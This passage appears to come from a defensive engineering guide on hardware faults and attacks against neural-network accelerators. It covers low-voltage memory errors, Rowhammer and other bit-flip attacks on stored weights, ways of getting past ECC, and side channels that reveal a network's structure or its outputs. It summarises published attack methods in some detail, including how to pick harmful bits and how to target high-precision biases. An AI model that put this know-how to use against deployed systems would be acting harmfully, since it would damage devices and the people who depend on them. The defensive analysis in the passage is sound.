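The pattern of flips changes every time, so the network cannot learn to rely on particular cells. Including the clean weights protects accuracy at normal voltage. The flips begin only after the loss falls below a set level, because otherwise training may fail.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with per-layer clipping:

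| Network | No errors | 0.5% of bits wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, robust format only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| 8 bits, with clipping | 95.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 8 bits, with clipping and error training | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| 4 bits, with clipping and error training | 95.2% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

Most of the gain comes from clipping, which is also the easiest step to add to existing training code. Error training requires randomly choosing whether to flip each stored bit, which means 44 million choices per training step for this network. *MCEL* (2026) instead uses a loss function that increases the margin between the final scores, and reports that the network tolerates bit errors without any flips during training.

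### What the training saves

Stutz and colleagues report energy savings of about 20% at 8 bits with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8 points, and about 30% at 4 bits with a loss of less than 2 points. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, an earlier version of the work without per-layer clipping, reports losses of up to 1 point at 8 bits and 2.5 points at 4 bits for the same savings. The 2-point figure seems to be measured from the 4-bit network's own accuracy without bit errors. In the table, that network loses 1.8 points at a 1% error rate, but is then 2.3 points below the ordinary 8-bit network.

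These percentages refer to the energy of each SRAM access, not of the whole device. If SRAM used a quarter of a camera's energy, a 30% saving would reduce the total by 7.5%. The percentages don't include the additional saving from storing 4 bits instead of 8.

The tolerance carried over to the two measured chips without any training on their error patterns. Accuracy was 93.9% on the first chip, where about 0.86% of bits were wrong, and 92.7% on the chip with bad columns, where about 1.08% were wrong.

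Errors in activations and pixels are harder to tolerate than errors in weights. A network trained with weight errors at a 1% rate fell to 80.2% accuracy when 0.5% of its activation bits were wrong, and to 77.6% when 0.5% of the pixel bits were wrong. Activation errors occur again after every block of layers. Training against errors in weights, pixels and activations together lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 90.8%. A chip with separate memories for weights and activations, like the Edge TPU, could avoid the problem if its designer lowered only the weight memory's voltage.

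Networks also tolerate fewer bit errors on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, a network with ordinary quantisation lost more than 7 points of accuracy when one bit in 100,000 was wrong, and adding error training to clipping helped less than it had on CIFAR-10.

### Profiling each chip

A manufacturer can instead measure which cells fail on each chip and train the network around them. Stutz and colleagues tried this with a fixed pattern in which 2.5% of the bits were wrong. The network reached 92.1% accuracy on that pattern, but only 85.9% when they raised the voltage enough to leave 1% of the bits wrong. The remaining errors had all been present in training, but the network had come to depend on the errors that the higher voltage removed. A version of the network with clipped weights scored only 38.4% on random patterns with 2.5% of the bits wrong.

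Retraining for every chip is also slow. *eFAT* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) reports that one pass through ImageNet with a VGG16 network took about 150 minutes on one graphics card. One pass for each of 10,000 cameras would take nearly three years on that card. The paper's method reduces the work by retraining once for a group of chips, but this helps only when the chips share many faults. Two chips that each have independent faults in 4% of their parts have a combined fault rate of 7.84%, and the need for retraining grows steeply with the fault rate.

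Fault-aware quantisation uses the same measurements without retraining. In *FAQ*, Hanif and Shafique (2023) round each weight to the nearest value that its faulty cell can hold. Suppose a cell should store 43, but its bit worth 4 is stuck at 1, so the chip reads 47. Storing 44, which already has a 1 in that bit, reduces the error from 4 to 1. In simulations of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 4% of cells stuck, the method reduced the accuracy loss from 79.5 percentage points to 3.15. The conversion took less than 5% of the time needed for one training pass.

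The method needs an accurate fault map and a fixed place in memory for every weight. Temperature and ageing can change which cells fail, so a map made at the factory may become inaccurate. Every camera would also hold a slightly different network, which would make it harder to check that a network in the field is the one the manufacturer approved.

### Boosting voltage and limiting the range

Voltage boosting raises the memory's supply voltage enough to avoid errors while the rest of the chip stays at a low voltage. This uses extra energy and area but keeps the weights exact.

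A chip can also keep only the important bits at the higher voltage. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in 16 models. In bfloat16, every model stayed within its quality limit when they flipped any one of the four lowest bits. Their design stores low-order bits in a separate low-voltage section, which saves about 17% of read energy and adds about 4% to the memory's area. It applies to activations and other intermediate results, while the weights keep full error correction. *GAVINA* (2025) applies a similar idea to arithmetic by setting the supply voltage according to the significance of the bits in the current calculation.

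Range limits discard the extreme values that errors produce, without preventing the errors themselves. Shafique and colleagues, for example, clipped activations in VGG-16. Clipping catches the enormous activation that a flipped high bit can produce, but not a wrong activation of normal size.

In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) build a range limit into the array. They simulated a 2-nanometre accelerator with its SRAM at 0.7 volts and its arithmetic at 0.5 volts. Signals pass through the circuits more slowly at low voltage. The highest bits of each running total are the first to arrive too late, because they depend on the longest chain of carries. These timing errors in a single arithmetic unit reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%.

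Their design ignores the unreliable high bits and trains the network not to need them. With 8-bit inputs and 14 reliable bits, the integer weights *w* of each neuron must satisfy

Σ|*w*| ≤ (2¹⁴ − 2)/(2⁸ − 1) ≈ 64

A neuron with hundreds of inputs can meet this limit only if most of its weights are zero or tiny, so the method also prunes the network and uses fewer bits. It used 39% less energy on average than running everything at 0.7 volts, but only 12 to 20% less than running the same array at 0.5 volts with a clock slow enough to prevent errors. The evaluation measured accuracy but did not test attacks.

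### Undervolting as a defence

*Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) proposes using the errors caused by low voltage to protect against adversarial examples. Memory errors are poorly suited to this because the same cells keep failing. An attacker who holds the device can measure which cells fail and account for them in a white-box attack, as they could with the fixed errors of an approximate multiplier.

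Omidi and colleagues trained three image networks on a graphics card at its lowest stable voltage, then ran them at normal voltage. Training at the lower voltage cut the card's power by 34 to 39%, almost exactly as the square law predicts. The networks were more accurate under PGD attacks than those trained at normal voltage, even when both had adversarial training, but the deepest network gained less.

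The cause is uncertain. Nearly all the errors were in the low-order digits of floating-point numbers and were too small to affect the accuracy of a finished network. The comparison also needs to be repeated over several training runs and tested with a gradient-free attack before a designer relies on it.

### Voltage control as an attack surface

Many chips let software adjust voltage and clock frequency to suit the workload. Manufacturers specify which voltages and frequencies are safe together, but on some chips the operating system's kernel can set each separately. A fast clock with too little voltage causes errors, and an attacker can create that combination without touching the device. The same voltage regulators also supply the protected areas that are meant to stay safe from a compromised operating system. *V0LTpwn* (2019) describes an attack that alters calculations inside such areas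 on Intel processors, which Intel confirmed. *Lightning* (2021) applies the same kind of attack to neural networks on Nvidia graphics processors, whose drivers could lower the voltage far enough to cause faults.

The attack has demanding requirements. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with full control of the ordinary operating system. On many chips the attacker would also have to discover undocumented controls. Voltage changes slowly, and on the Intel processors in the paper's survey more than 500,000 instructions ran between changes, so hitting a chosen instruction was impractical. Some processors crash before they produce a usable error. But an attacker who only wants a gate camera to mislabel people doesn't need precise timing.

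Intel responded by restricting software's access to the voltage control, which also limits fine-grained energy saving. Arm recommends a similar restriction, but Le Gonidec and colleagues found no official documentation from chip vendors confirming that it is in place. They found no protection in the protected-area designs based on RISC-V, an open processor standard. An edge manufacturer therefore has to ask the chip's vendor what restricts access to the voltage control.

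Running an accelerator below *V*min on purpose makes it harder to define which voltages to permit. *Lightning* warns that attackers may be able to use even permitted settings, and on such an accelerator some permitted settings cause errors by design. If the designer trained the network for an error rate of 1% and the lowest permitted setting produces 10%, an attacker can ruin the network's accuracy without leaving the permitted range. The hardware should block any voltage below the lowest one at which the designer has tested the shipped network, with a margin for weak chips, temperature and ageing.

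Tamper sensors also need testing at low voltage. *Chypnosis* (2025) examined a circuit meant to randomise stored data when it detects a stopped clock. The circuit worked at normal voltage. When the researchers stopped the clock by lowering the voltage, the sensor detected the stop, but the stored data did not change.

Random bit error training helps against an attacker who can only lower the weight memory's voltage, up to roughly the error rate used in training. It does not protect against errors caused by late signals in the arithmetic units, and it gives much less protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. Stutz and colleagues trained one network with about 880,000 random flips at a time, and 320 chosen flips still cut its accuracy to 66.1%.

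Low-voltage memory can also hide such tampering. If the low voltage is expected to corrupt 80,000 bits, a checksum of the weights will never match, so it cannot reveal a few hundred deliberate flips. The device has to check the weights before loading them into low-voltage memory and reload them regularly to remove any flips made since.

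## Protecting stored weights from deliberate bit flips

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs very few flips to destroy a network's accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

### Why a few chosen flips are enough

The effects of random flips mostly cancel out. Suppose each flip moves the correct label's score up or down by 0.001. After 10,000 random flips, the score has typically moved by only √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. An attacker who picks only flips that lower the score can lower it by 0.1 with 100 flips, or with ten if each lowers it by 0.01.

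To find the harmful bits, the attacker can estimate the effect of each flip:

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

Here the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. In the earlier 8-bit example, flipping a weight's highest bit changes it by 0.9, and flipping its lowest bit changes it by 0.007. By this estimate, flipping the highest bit of a weight with a gradient of 2 does about 25,000 times as much harm as flipping the lowest bit of a weight with a gradient of 0.01. The estimate is only accurate for small changes, so Rakin and colleagues combined it with a search that looks for the next bit after each flip.

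This search needs the exact weights and some test data, but later attacks need less. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes a way to pick weights without any data, and flipping the signs of two of them reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%.

### How the number format limits the damage

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a weight of 0.3504, which is 1.40 × 2⁻². In the 32-bit format, the chip stores the exponent −2 as 125, or 01111101 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits turns 125 into 253 and the weight into 1.40 × 2¹²⁶. An integer format has no exponent, so a bit flip can't move the weight outside the range the format covers.

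| Format | Stored weight | After the most harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.35 | 1.2 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.35 | 23,000 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.007 | 0.35 | −0.55 |
| 4-bit integer, scale 0.127 | 0.38 | −0.64 |

Researchers found the floating-point weakness first. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied 19 image networks with 32-bit weights and found that one well-chosen flip could destroy more than 90% of a network's accuracy. Many weights are vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit, which is 0 in any weight smaller than 2. Changing it to 1 makes the weight enormously larger. Even an attacker who could not see where the flips landed damaged a 32-bit VGG16. After conversion to 8 bits, the network had no weights that an attacker could exploit this way with a single flip.

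Experiments on hardware gave similar results. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, stored four ImageNet networks on an embedded memory chip and disturbed it with electromagnetic pulses from a low-cost generator. With 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights, a single pulse destroyed almost all accuracy. Networks with integer weights lost less, especially the largest, VGG-11, which stayed at around 70% accuracy with 8-bit weights. Breier and colleagues consider 8 bits the best compromise. They also cite an experiment in which small 8-bit networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy when pulses were applied during weight loading, while larger ones lost less. Small networks, the kind that edge devices run, have less redundancy to absorb the damage.

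Quantisation therefore reduces the risk from a single flip, but Rakin and colleagues' 13 flips were in a quantised network.

### From simulation to real memory

The 2019 attack on quantised networks was a simulation. To carry it out in practice, an attacker must change bits in memory that their program has no permission to write to, and a weakness in DRAM makes this possible.

A DRAM cell stores its bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the memory refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells are arranged in rows, and each time the chip opens a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. A program that opens the same rows often enough between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. This attack, called Rowhammer, has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the first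 flip took 139,000 openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power kind used in phones. Manufacturers responded with circuits that refresh the rows next to frequently opened ones, but attackers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade them.

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used Rowhammer to attack quantised networks stored in real DRAM. The attack needed 3 bit flips for LeNet, 5 for VGG-11 and 7 for VGG-13. In networks like VGG, most of the flips were in the early layers, because the error grows as it passes through the later ones.

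### Graphics cards and the failure of ECC

Graphics cards use a different kind of memory, GDDR, and until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on it. The GPUHammer attack produced eight flips in the four memory banks tested on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card. In each of five ImageNet networks with 16-bit floating-point weights, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight reduced accuracy to below 1%. The worst drop was from 80% to 0.1%.

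All eight flips were isolated, so an ordinary error-correcting code (ECC) would have repaired them. Lin and colleagues report that turning on ECC slows inference by up to 10% and takes 6.25% of the card's memory. They found no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take control of the tables that determine which memory each program can access. They then changed one branch instruction in a shared mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of networks from as much as 80% to 0%. The attack left the weights unchanged, so a defence that checks only the weights would not have detected it. The team assumed that ECC was off, which was the default at two cloud providers they checked.

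ECC failed a few months later. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to disturb GDDR memory much more intensely:

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

With so many flips, some land in the same word. In tests of four banks on each of four cards, 387 words had two flips, which ECC detects but can't correct, and 2 had three, which ECC can mistake for a single error and correct wrongly. These words contained fewer than 1% of all the flips, and ECC would have corrected the rest.

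But a few errors are enough for an attack. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The corrupted data also stayed usable for about 10 milliseconds after the error, which was long enough for an attacker to take control of the host computer if it lacked a common memory protection. A triple flip allowed this even with that protection. An attacker who controls the host can replace the weights outright. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper came out.

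### What carries over to edge memory

The underlying weakness does carry over. The *GPUBreach* paper lists earlier work that flipped bits in LPDDR4 to LPDDR6 memory and on Arm processors, in some cases despite ECC. Researchers have also used the graphics unit inside an Arm chip to attack the LPDDR memory it shares with the processor. The lesson about ECC also carries over, since a given code has the same limits in any memory.

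The flip counts from the three graphics-card studies do not predict how many flips would occur in LPDDR, because the studies did not test it and their access patterns depend on details of Nvidia's memory controllers and GDDR6 chips. GPUThor produced no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2 memory, nor on newer cards with GDDR6. The memory on those cards may be safer, or it may only need a different access pattern. An edge designer should therefore ask the memory supplier for Rowhammer test results instead of estimating the risk from graphics cards.

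The attacker also needs to run a program on the device. A phone or a car's entertainment computer routinely runs other companies' software. The gate camera runs only its maker's software, so an attacker would first have to break into it, and could then probably do worse things than flip bits. The camera is more likely to be attacked by someone who climbs up to it with a pulse generator. Pulses and lasers can also corrupt weights that never leave the chip, so keeping everything in SRAM stops Rowhammer but not these attacks.

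### Attacking a quantised network without its weights

Until recently, an attacker also needed to know the weights and flip exactly the right bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* by exploiting the values that an "8-bit" network stores at higher precision. Biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its total, usually stay at 32 bits, and language models keep some normalisation weights in floating point.

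In the earlier example, a bias uses the scale of the products it is added to, 0.007 × 6/255, or about 0.000165. Flipping the highest bit of a 32-bit bias changes it by 2³¹ × 0.000165, or about 350,000. Flipping any of the upper 16 bits changes it by more than 10, while the activations only range from 0 to 6. The neuron is then stuck at 0 or 6 whatever the input image.

These numbers are a small part of the network, so random flips seldom reveal the weakness. In the six image and speech networks tested, 90.3 to 99.8% of the bits were in 8-bit weights. In ResNet18, one random flip in the 32-bit part lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, compared with 0 for a flip in the 8-bit part. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in only the high-precision part, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in at least 81.5% of runs for all ten networks. The median successful run needed at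 most 24 flips, and often only a few.

The attack, called CoarseHammer, requires an ordinary program running on the same device as the network and weights stored in DRAM that is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The attacker must have worked out the network's structure, but doesn't need to know its weights. The team ran the whole attack on an Intel server with two 8 GB DDR4 modules and evaded the modules' built-in protection. About 37 in every million bits could be flipped. The median accuracy of all ten networks fell to within 2.2 points of guessing. ResNet50, the most resistant, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%. Each attack took 24 to 32 seconds, and fewer than 3% of runs crashed the program under attack.

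The attack can use any bit in the right region, so it also works on memory with far fewer flippable bits. In simulations with one flippable bit per 100 million, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while the original bit-flip attack, DeepHammer and a third method never succeeded. Reducing the weights to 6 or 4 bits did not help, because the biases stayed at 32 bits.

The server is not an edge device, but three of the networks are small enough for microcontrollers. The smallest, which recognises spoken commands, keeps 9.7% of its bits at 32-bit precision. Up to 32 random flips across the whole network reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. Random errors may therefore also be a problem for low-voltage designs with 32-bit biases. Stutz and colleagues quantised the biases along with everything else, so the tolerance they found may not apply to such networks. The designer should keep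 32-bit biases in memory that runs at full voltage.

### Whether pruning makes damage easier

Pruning removes redundancy, so each remaining weight should matter more. In *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, Guillemé and colleagues simulated random faults in 8-bit networks and found that more aggressively pruned networks were more sensitive to them.

When errors are random, a pruned layer's smaller size partly makes up for the greater damage each flip can do. The million-weight layer from the section on pruning shrinks from 1 MB to 0.225 MB at 90% sparsity. At the same error rate, it has about 4.4 times fewer wrong bits, so the pruned layer is worse off only if the average flip does more than 4.4 times as much damage. The smaller size doesn't give this protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

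Unstructured pruning also gives the attacker something new to aim at. The chip has to store where each surviving weight belongs, and a flip there connects the weight to the wrong input or output without changing its value. Lee and Chandrakasan, in *SparseBFA*, searched for the most harmful flips of this kind:

| Network and dataset | Weights removed | Flips to failure | Flips, first and last layers excluded |
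|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | 94.4% | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 92.5% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Failure means accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10 or below 1% on Tiny ImageNet. The flip counts are averages. Sparser networks failed after fewer flips. Random flips did little harm, as in unpruned networks.

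These measurements suggest that heavily pruned networks are easier to damage on purpose, although the comparison is imperfect because an unpruned network stores no positions to attack. The storage format also matters. If the 90% pruned layer marks its surviving weights with one bit per position, those marks take up 0.125 MB of the layer's 0.225 MB, or more than half. If the chip packs the weights one after another, a single wrong mark can also shift every weight that follows. Structured pruning leaves a smaller ordinary network with no positions to corrupt, which is an advantage on a device exposed to bit flips.

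### Defences that later attacks got around

Several defences made Rakin and colleagues' search much harder but then failed against a different attack. The best-known is binarisation, which reduces each weight to a single bit, so a flip can only change the weight's sign. It raised the average number of flips needed to break a ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, but Stutz and colleagues report that other researchers soon defeated it with an attack that aimed for a chosen wrong answer instead of general failure. Binarisation also leaves the high-precision parameters unchanged, since binarising them would reduce accuracy too much.

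The usual range limits, which can help against random errors, did nothing against CoarseHammer. Ranger, for example, clips each layer's activations to the largest values seen in training, but an 8-bit network already clips them in nearly the same way. The damaged neuron's output stays within the limit and is still wrong on every picture. Stricter limits on each channel lowered the attack's success on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but left it at 96.8% or more on the other five networks.

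Aegis adds extra classifiers partway through the network and answers from a randomly chosen one, so an error in a late layer often has no effect. This raised the number of flips the original attack needed by up to 38.4 times. CoarseHammer's median rose only from 4 to 6 flips, because its targets were mostly in the first layers, which feed almost all the classifiers.

Some integrity checks have a similar gap. RADAR protects the highest bits of the 8-bit weights, and HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient search would choose. Abumandour and colleagues did not run their attack against either check, but it avoids the bits that they protect. A version of ECC that stores its check bits inside the weights also leaves the biases unprotected. Bit-flip defences need testing against adaptive attacks as much as defences against adversarial examples do.

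### Training against chosen flips

Adversarial bit error training applies adversarial training to a network's weights. Stutz and colleagues first built a stronger attack by adapting projected gradient descent (PGD) to stored weights. The attack limits its changes to a set number of flipped bits, with at most one per weight. They then ran this attack during training, so the network learned to work with the damaged weights.

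Training on chosen flips gave a test error of 26.22% (about 74% accuracy) against up to 320 chosen flips, compared with an error of more than 90% for an ordinary network. Weight clipping and training on random flips already gave 66% accuracy, so most of the protection comes from methods that a low-voltage design would use anyway. Training on chosen flips had been judged unpromising in the work that developed binarisation, but this result shows that it can help.

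The method needs no extra hardware or energy on the device, but a camera that mislabels a quarter of its pictures is still unreliable. Attackers may also be able to flip more than 320 bits in vulnerable memory. These networks had quantised biases, so the result provides little evidence about a chip that stores biases at 32 bits.

### Checking and encrypting the weights

An integrity check compares the stored network with a short tag calculated from the approved version. Checking every parameter, including biases, scales and the positions of pruned weights, avoids the gaps that selective checks leave. The tag should depend on a secret key inside the chip, because otherwise someone who can rewrite the memory can also replace the tag with a matching one.

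The energy used for checking depends on how often the device checks its weights. Reading a 5 MB network from DRAM at 120 pJ per byte takes 0.6 millijoules, not counting the check's own arithmetic. That is more than twice the 0.23 millijoules that the earlier example network, with 100 million MACs, uses for arithmetic. A camera that processes 100 pictures a second could check once a second, which would add only 0.006 millijoules per picture, but it might use damaged weights for up to a second. A chip that fetches its weights from DRAM for every picture can check them as they arrive, without reading them twice.

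Memory encryption protects the weights from theft, and an attacker who can't read them can't calculate gradients. But encryption alone doesn't detect changed bits, so it can't replace an integrity check. In some schemes, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the weight. In others, it scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which could hold sixteen 8-bit weights or four 32-bit biases. CoarseHammer succeeds with random bit flips in the biases, so it could exploit this scrambling.

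ECC's error log can also give early warning of an attack. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker has to search for weak cells first, which causes errors that ECC detects. A sudden rise in corrected errors is therefore a reason to reload the network and alert the manufacturer. On Nvidia's cards, though, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

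| Defence | Protection | Main gap | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs one flip per word, detects two | Three flips in a word; crashes after two | 6.25 to 12.5% more memory; up to 10% slower on an A6000 |
| Separating programs in DRAM | Stops Rowhammer between programs | Pulses and lasers | 7.2% more memory on average (Citadel), up to 50% (ZebRAM) |
| Keyed check of all parameters | Detects any change | Flips between checks; altered program code | About 0.6 mJ plus arithmetic per check of 5 MB |
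| Encryption alone | Hides the weights | Doesn't detect flips | Depends on block size |
| Clipping and adversarial bit error training | About 74% accuracy after 320 chosen flips | More flips; 32-bit biases | Longer training |
| Binarisation | Many more flips needed in a gradient search | Targeted attacks; high-precision parameters | Lower accuracy |

For most edge devices, the best place to start is a keyed check of the whole network, with a clean signed copy in flash storage to reload from. This combination works whether the flips come from another program, a pulse or a failing cell. The check should also cover the program code, as the altered mathematics library showed.

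The biases are worth protecting separately because they are small. ResNet18's take up about 20 kB of an 11 MB network, so they fit easily in on-chip memory, where Rowhammer can't reach them. If they must stay in DRAM, storing three copies far apart and taking a majority vote on each bit would add only about 0.4% to the network's size. An attacker would then have to flip the same bit in two of the copies. The published tests against CoarseHammer include neither measure, so a designer who adopts one should repeat the attack on the finished device.

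## Limiting what skipped work leaks and what it lets an attacker waste

When a chip skips zeros, compresses its data or stops early, its running time, power draw and memory traffic depend on the input image and the neural network. Anyone who can measure these quantities may therefore learn about both. An attacker who controls the image can also make the chip do more work than its designer planned for.

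### How skipped work becomes visible

Accelerators have some built-in protection against timing attacks. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of them follow a fixed schedule without conditional branches, so their timing reveals only coarse information, such as the number of cycles a layer takes. Many arithmetic units also work at once, which makes the power draw of each harder to distinguish.

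Skipping work weakens this protection, and what leaks depends on how the chip handles zeros. Some chips turn off a multiplier's clock when one of its inputs is zero, then wait for the cycle to end. This saves energy but no time, so zeros affect only the power draw. Other chips skip to the next non-zero number, so zeros change the running time too. If a chip also compresses a layer's results before writing them to DRAM, the number of bytes written shows roughly how many results were non-zero, even when the bytes are encrypted.

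In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) measured how input values affect the energy use of AMX, a matrix unit in Intel's server processors. One operation used 12 nanojoules when its inputs were all zeros and 15 when they were all ones. The gap remained when the researchers locked the clock frequency, which ruled out frequency scaling as the cause.

Turning off an idle unit can also leak information. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) used timing differences caused by AMX's power gating to infer whether a model had seen particular data in training. In *GATEBLEED*, they describe the leak as "not rooted in a bug but in a power optimization".

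### Finding the structure of a pruned network

Earlier attacks worked out the structure of a dense network from its memory traffic. A layer's results go out to DRAM and come back as the next layer's input, so the first read of a newly written address marks a layer boundary. The chip only reads the weights, which makes them easy to tell apart from activations. An attacker can then count the bytes of each to get equations for the layer's dimensions. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, and few plausible layers have exactly that number. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports recovering the structures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and the object detector YOLOv2.

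Pruning stopped attackers from inferring a layer's dimensions directly from its traffic. If the designer has removed an unknown share of the weights, 5,000 bytes of compressed weights could come from layers of many different sizes. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) explains how HuffDuff, an attack from the same year, got round this problem by examining the edges of the input image.

In a one-dimensional example, a filter of width 3 slides along a row of 32 inputs, all zero except for a single 1, and produces 32 outputs. If the 1 is in the middle of the row, the filter touches it at three positions, so three outputs are non-zero. If the 1 is at the edge, one of those positions falls outside the row, so only two outputs are non-zero. The table gives the number of non-zero outputs as the 1 moves inwards from the edge, ignoring biases and the function that removes negative values.

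| Filter | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Width 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Width 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Width 5, with the 2nd and 4th weights pruned | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The count stops rising at the 2nd position for width 3, the 3rd for width 5 and the 4th for width 7, so the width is one less than twice that position. In the middle of the row, the pruned filter gives the same count as the filter of width 3, so an attacker who measured only there could not tell them apart. Their counts differ at the edge because the pruned filter still reaches two positions to either side. This method fails only if pruning has removed the outermost weights from every filter in the layer, in which case the layer is effectively narrower anyway.

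HuffDuff applies this to pictures by moving one bright pixel across an otherwise black image and counting the non-zero results. It targets accelerators that compress their activations and mainly recovers the filter size of each layer. The attacker must feed in chosen pictures and watch the memory bus, which someone who has taken a gate camera home could realistically do. When Shrivastava and Sarangi illustrated the attack on a five-layer version of LeNet, the edge effect was strongest in the first layer and weaker, but still visible, in deeper layers. Encrypting the weights does not help, because it leaves the number of non-zero results unchanged.

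An attacker who knows the network's structure can train a closer substitute and so prepare better transfer attacks, even though filter sizes alone do not provide a working copy of the network.

### Guessing what the camera saw

Skipped work can reveal a network's structure, which stays the same for every picture, but it can also reveal something new each time the camera runs. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) studied networks that skip different activations or whole channels depending on the picture. This dynamic pruning can halve the calculations in a ResNet and cut those in a VGG network to a fifth.

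Their attacker owns a copy of the network and can see which addresses the victim's chip reads and writes, but not the encrypted data. The attacker runs pictures through the copy, records how much the chip skips in each channel, and trains a small model to predict the label from that record. Applied to the victim's memory traffic, the model guesses the label without any access to the picture:

| Network and dataset | Random guess | Attacker's accuracy | After grouping |
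|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.1% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| CifarNet with channel skipping, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 61.6% | – |

The first four networks had no special pruning mechanism. They used the ordinary function that replaces negative values with zero, and the chip compressed the zeros. Many efficient accelerators also compress zeros, so they may have the same leak even if their designers never added dynamic pruning.

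The last column covers a simple defence that shows the attacker only how many groups of 8 or 16 activations contain a non-zero value. The defence lowered the attacker's accuracy but left it far above chance. All of these results come from simulations, and Wu and colleagues list success on a real system as an open question.

*SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) describes predicting the class from the timing of embedded networks that exploit sparsity. Asher and colleagues ran their attack on real server hardware, against a service that looked up a patient's hidden record and used it in a prediction. From the response time, the returned label and the patient's non-sensitive details, they guessed which of ten surgical procedures the record contained. They were right 61% of the time on AMX and 70% on an Nvidia A100. Running times differed by 20,000 to 30,000 clock cycles, enough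 to measure over a network. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended software defences.

An attacker at the gate has an easier job because the camera has only four labels. They can also probably get the copy the attack needs by buying another camera of the same model.

### Measurements on edge and programmable chips

A dense network leaks information even without skipping, because its layers do different amounts of work. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes how researchers at the university used this to copy the structure of networks running on Google's Edge TPU. They placed an electromagnetic probe on the chip and compared the signal with recordings from an identical chip. Matching a whole network at once would have taken too much computation, so they worked layer by layer. They compared the first layer with 5,000 stored signatures,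 then used the best match to choose 5,000 candidates for the next layer, and so on.

The method recovered the layer details with 99.91% accuracy. For a 50-layer network, it makes about 250,000 comparisons, all against signatures from the attacker's own chip. The attacker needs access to the victim's device only to record it while it runs. The researchers reported the weakness to Google.

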